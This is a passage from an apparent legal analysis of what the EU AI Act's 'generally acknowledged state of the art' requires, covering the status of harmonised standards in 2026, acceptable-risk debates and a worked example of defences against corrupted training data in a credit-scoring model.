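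"Taking into account" therefore reduces the difference between the tiers but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, a hiring tool's provider has a competitor with a stronger defence against manipulated applications. Under tier 1, the provider could leave that defence out of its documentation until most of the industry had adopted it. Under tier 2, or an EU standard close to it, the provider would have to examine the defence and either use it or explain why not, perhaps because it would make the tool reject too many honest applicants. A market surveillance authority could then check whether the explanation was true.

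## What the phrase demands when practice is unsettled

Article 8(1) assumes that the AI field has generally acknowledged methods. In his 2023 analysis of the Commission's proposal, Schuett thought it was probably too early for a generally acknowledged state of the art in AI risk management. No harmonised standards on the subject existed, and he found only one paper that examined the Act's risk management article. He expected the European standards to take several years. Until then, he suggested, providers could use two general frameworks as a rough guide: one from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894.

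### Whether it is still too early

Schuett's doubt no longer holds for the risk management process. NIST and ISO both published their frameworks in early 2023, and the draft of the European standard EN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), uses much the same sequence of steps as Article 9. A provider that skipped one of these steps could hardly argue that specialists don't recognise it. But the field has not agreed how much risk is acceptable. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires providers to set objective criteria for this themselves.

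Whether there is an established way to measure accuracy depends on what the system is for. Lenders have compared credit-scoring models for decades by how reliably each model ranks borrowers who repay above borrowers who default. Systems that summarise asylum interviews have no comparably established measure. Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists standards for measuring accuracy in computer vision and language processing as still under development in July 2026. Even people who use the same metric may disagree about what score is good enough.

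Engineers can test a system's robustness, but they have no agreed standard for what counts as passing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with methods such as stress testing, checks for changes in the incoming data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic copy of the live system. Several of these methods come from ordinary software engineering and IT auditing, where they are well established. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's provisions on robustness are "insufficiently specified", and that nobody yet knows how detailed the standards will be.

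Writers on the Act use the word "robustness" in different ways. When discussing misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses it to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards. Article 15 deals with most such attacks under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to errors and faults.

In cybersecurity, specialists agree more about the attacks than about the defences. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) finds eight requirements in Article 15, six of which address risks specific to AI, including data poisoning. The draft of EN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers similar risks and sorts the measures against each kind of attack by whether they prevent, detect, respond to or resolve it, or limit its effects. But the draft warns that the techniques are still evolving and "cannot be equally mature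 or available" for every type of system. A compliance checklist for hiring tools in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks providers which threshold indicates an appropriate level of cybersecurity but does not give one.

### The standards in late 2026

CEN and Cenelec could settle some of this through harmonised standards, but they are late with the ones that matter most here.

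| Standard | Subject | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| EN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft out for comment from 7 May |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15(5)) | Draft out for comment from 7 May |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy (Article 15) | Project begun on 4 August |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness (Article 15) | Project begun on 4 August |

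EN 18286 was the first standard in support of the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation. The standard covers how a provider organises its compliance work, so it cannot be used to determine how well a particular system must resist an attack.

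EN 18228 is well behind schedule. According to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the comment stage was due on 12 February 2025, but it began about fifteen months later. Germany's comment period ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The catalogue gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, a month after the Commission's standardisation request expires, so the Commission may have to extend the request. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after the standard was adopted. At the same pace, it would cite EN 18228 in mid-2027, about five months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

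Standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. The start dates come from two entries titled *AI trustworthiness framework* on the website of DIN, the German standards institute. Work on these subjects may have started earlier, but providers could easily reach the December 2027 date without a cited standard on either.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage ends positively, and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Providers would get the standard sooner, but if experts had raised serious objections that the drafters had not yet answered, the first version would be weaker evidence of what the field generally acknowledges.

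EN 18228 also defines the disputed phrase. Its definition largely follows the Commission's, but it treats "state of the art" and "generally acknowledged state of the art" as a single term. It also restores the words "currently and generally" before "accepted as good practice in technology", which makes it slightly more favourable to tier 1 than the Commission's definition.

### What the presumption of conformity proves

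If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has cited, conformity is presumed and public authorities have to disprove it, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the standards. The Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it.

The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. The draft of EN 18228 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, so following it could support a presumption that the provider chose and applied its criteria properly. But it would be poor evidence that the risk the provider accepted was low enough, because nobody on the standards committee had considered that level.

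Under Article 82 of the Act, if a system complies but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, an authority must require the provider or another responsible firm to deal with the risk.

Critics have also questioned how open the standards process is. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for Article 8(1) because a standard is better evidence of general acknowledgement if outsiders can see who agreed to it and what they disputed.

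### Benchmarks, guidelines and common specifications

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. It does not mention cybersecurity. The checklist for hiring tools includes an item on whether the provider has looked for "EU-approved benchmarks", but Article 15(2) creates no approval procedure. A benchmark would also help only with measurement. If one scoring model withstands 80% of simulated faults and another withstands 95%, someone still has to decide whether 80% is appropriate for a lender.

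Commission guidelines could help with that decision. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, taking due account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but national authorities would probably follow them. The drafts that the Commission released in May 2026 instead cover which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 by early December.

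If the standards are not delivered or prove inadequate, the Commission may adopt common specifications under Article 41. These would put more pressure on providers than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### Whether a gap in practice excuses the provider

Where no standard exists and practice varies, lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from Article 8(1).

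One view is that the phrase adds little when practice is unsettled, because there is no generally acknowledged method for a provider to take into account. If an authority picked one of several competing methods and called it the state of the art, it would be setting the rule after the provider had acted, and the provider might face a large fine for having chosen a different method.

On the other view, the duties apply whether or not the field has agreed how to meet them. Article 9 requires acceptable residual risk, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness. The state of the art helps to determine what "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean, but Article 8(1) does not make its existence a condition of the duties. The provider must therefore choose a method and be able to defend the choice. Similarly, EN 18282 allows a provider to use an alternative where a technique is not "reasonably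 attainable", if it can justify this in the technical documentation.

The second view fits the text better. If a lack of consensus suspended the duties, providers would have the most freedom with the newest and least understood systems, which would be strange for a safety law. The first view is right that the phrase gives little guidance when practice is unsettled, and authorities should consider the concern about fairness when they set penalties. Article 99 provides for this by making the fine depend partly on whether the breach was negligent or intentional. A provider that tested the competing methods and chose the wrong one should face a lower fine than one that tested none.

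The two sides also rely on different parts of the definition of "state of the art". One emphasises the "developed stage of technical capability". Some such stage always exists, even if it is low, so this side will always find a state of the art to apply. The other emphasises general acceptance as good practice, and will sometimes find no state of the art because no practice has been generally accepted.

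### How much risk reduction is enough

Schuett found only one paper on Article 9, by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino. They asked how to judge whether residual risk is acceptable and, Schuett reports, favoured weighing costs against benefits. In a later article, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), they criticised the Commission's proposal for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" in light of the state of the art. They argued that a narrow reading of this requirement was unworkable because a provider can almost always reduce a risk further by spending more or making the product less useful. They preferred a standard of reasonableness, drawing on negligence law and medical device regulation. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to have a say, since whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on values.

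The final Act only partly adopts their position. It limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, but applies the stricter test of technical feasibility to design measures. It also lacks the medical device regulation's explanation that reducing risk "as far as possible" must not worsen the balance of benefits and risks.

A cost-benefit test can be stricter than tier 1, since it favours using a cheap and effective safeguard that is rare only because the industry has been slow to adopt it. It can also be more lenient than tier 2 when an available safeguard costs far more than the harm it prevents.

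### An example: corrupted data in credit scoring

Suppose a company sells a model that scores loan applicants and retrains it on repayment records from many lenders and brokers. A dishonest broker could submit false records that teach the model to reject people who would have repaid. To use invented figures, the company estimates a 10% chance each year that such an attack succeeds, and that a successful attack would cause 5,000 wrongful refusals. Without any defence, the company should therefore expect an average of 500 wrongful refusals a year.

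The company considers three defences and would add them in this order:

| Defence | Use in the industry | Yearly cost | Expected wrongful refusals afterwards | Cost per refusal avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sources and screening out unusual records | 27 of 30 vendors | €40,000 | 300 | €200 |
| Training separate models on separate parts of the data and comparing their scores | 2 of 30 vendors, for three years, with good independent tests | €150,000 | 100 | €750 |
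| Removing the influence of suspicious records after training | None; one laboratory reports success | €400,000 | 60, if the laboratory is right | €10,000 |

In the next table, "due" means the company must use the defence or have a good reason not to, because Article 8(1) only requires it to take the state of the art into account.

| Reading of Article 8(1) | Source checks | Separate models | Removing influence |
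|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Due | Not due | Not due |
| Tier 2 | Due | Due | Not due |
| Tier 3 | Due | Due | Due if current research shows that it is necessary |
| Commission's definition | Due | Due if accepted as good practice | Normally not due |

The separate models are the hard case. Under the Commission's definition, the company can't dismiss them as experimental, because two vendors have used them for three years. The independent tests suggest that specialists accept them as good practice. Under the draft of EN 18228, the company could argue that a method used by two vendors is not "generally" accepted. An authority could answer that most specialists may approve of a method even if their employers haven't bought it yet.

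Comparing costs with benefits divides the measures in a similar way. If the company values the harm of a wrongful refusal at €1,500, the source checks and the separate models are worth their cost, but the experimental defence is not. If it values the harm at €500, only the source checks are worth their cost. The company would have to defend its figure, and a rejected applicant might put it much higher.

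The residual risk can make the choice of tier irrelevant. Suppose the company decided before testing that it would accept at most 150 expected wrongful refusals a year. Source checks alone leave 300, so even under tier 1 it would have to add the separate models or reduce the risk another way. With a limit of 350, source checks would be enough. Since the draft of EN 18228 doesn't set the limit, an authority would want to know why the company chose 350 when two competitors had a method that would reduce expected wrongful refusals to 100.

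The company should therefore record the evidence and reasons behind its choice. For the separate models, the file should contain the date of its review, the independent tests it consulted and the results on its own data, including any loss of accuracy. If the company rejects the separate models, it should explain why and justify the remaining risk. "Most competitors do not use this" would be a weak explanation on its own, because Article 9(5) refers to what is technically feasible. For the experimental defence, a short note that nobody has confirmed the laboratory's result, with a date for looking again, would probably be enough.

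Now suppose that two years later 24 of the 30 vendors train separate models, and that ready-made software has cut the yearly cost to €60,000, or €300 per refusal avoided. Every reading, including tier 1, would then require the defence. The company could still leave it out for a reason specific to its own product, such as having too little data to divide, but it could no longer cite the rest of the industry's practice as a reason.

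The company must also reconsider the systems that lenders already use, because Article 9 requires regular review throughout a system's life. This does not automatically require adding the new defence to every old system, but a residual risk of 300 wrongful refusals a year will be harder to call acceptable once most vendors have reduced theirs. If the company concludes that an old system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall that system.
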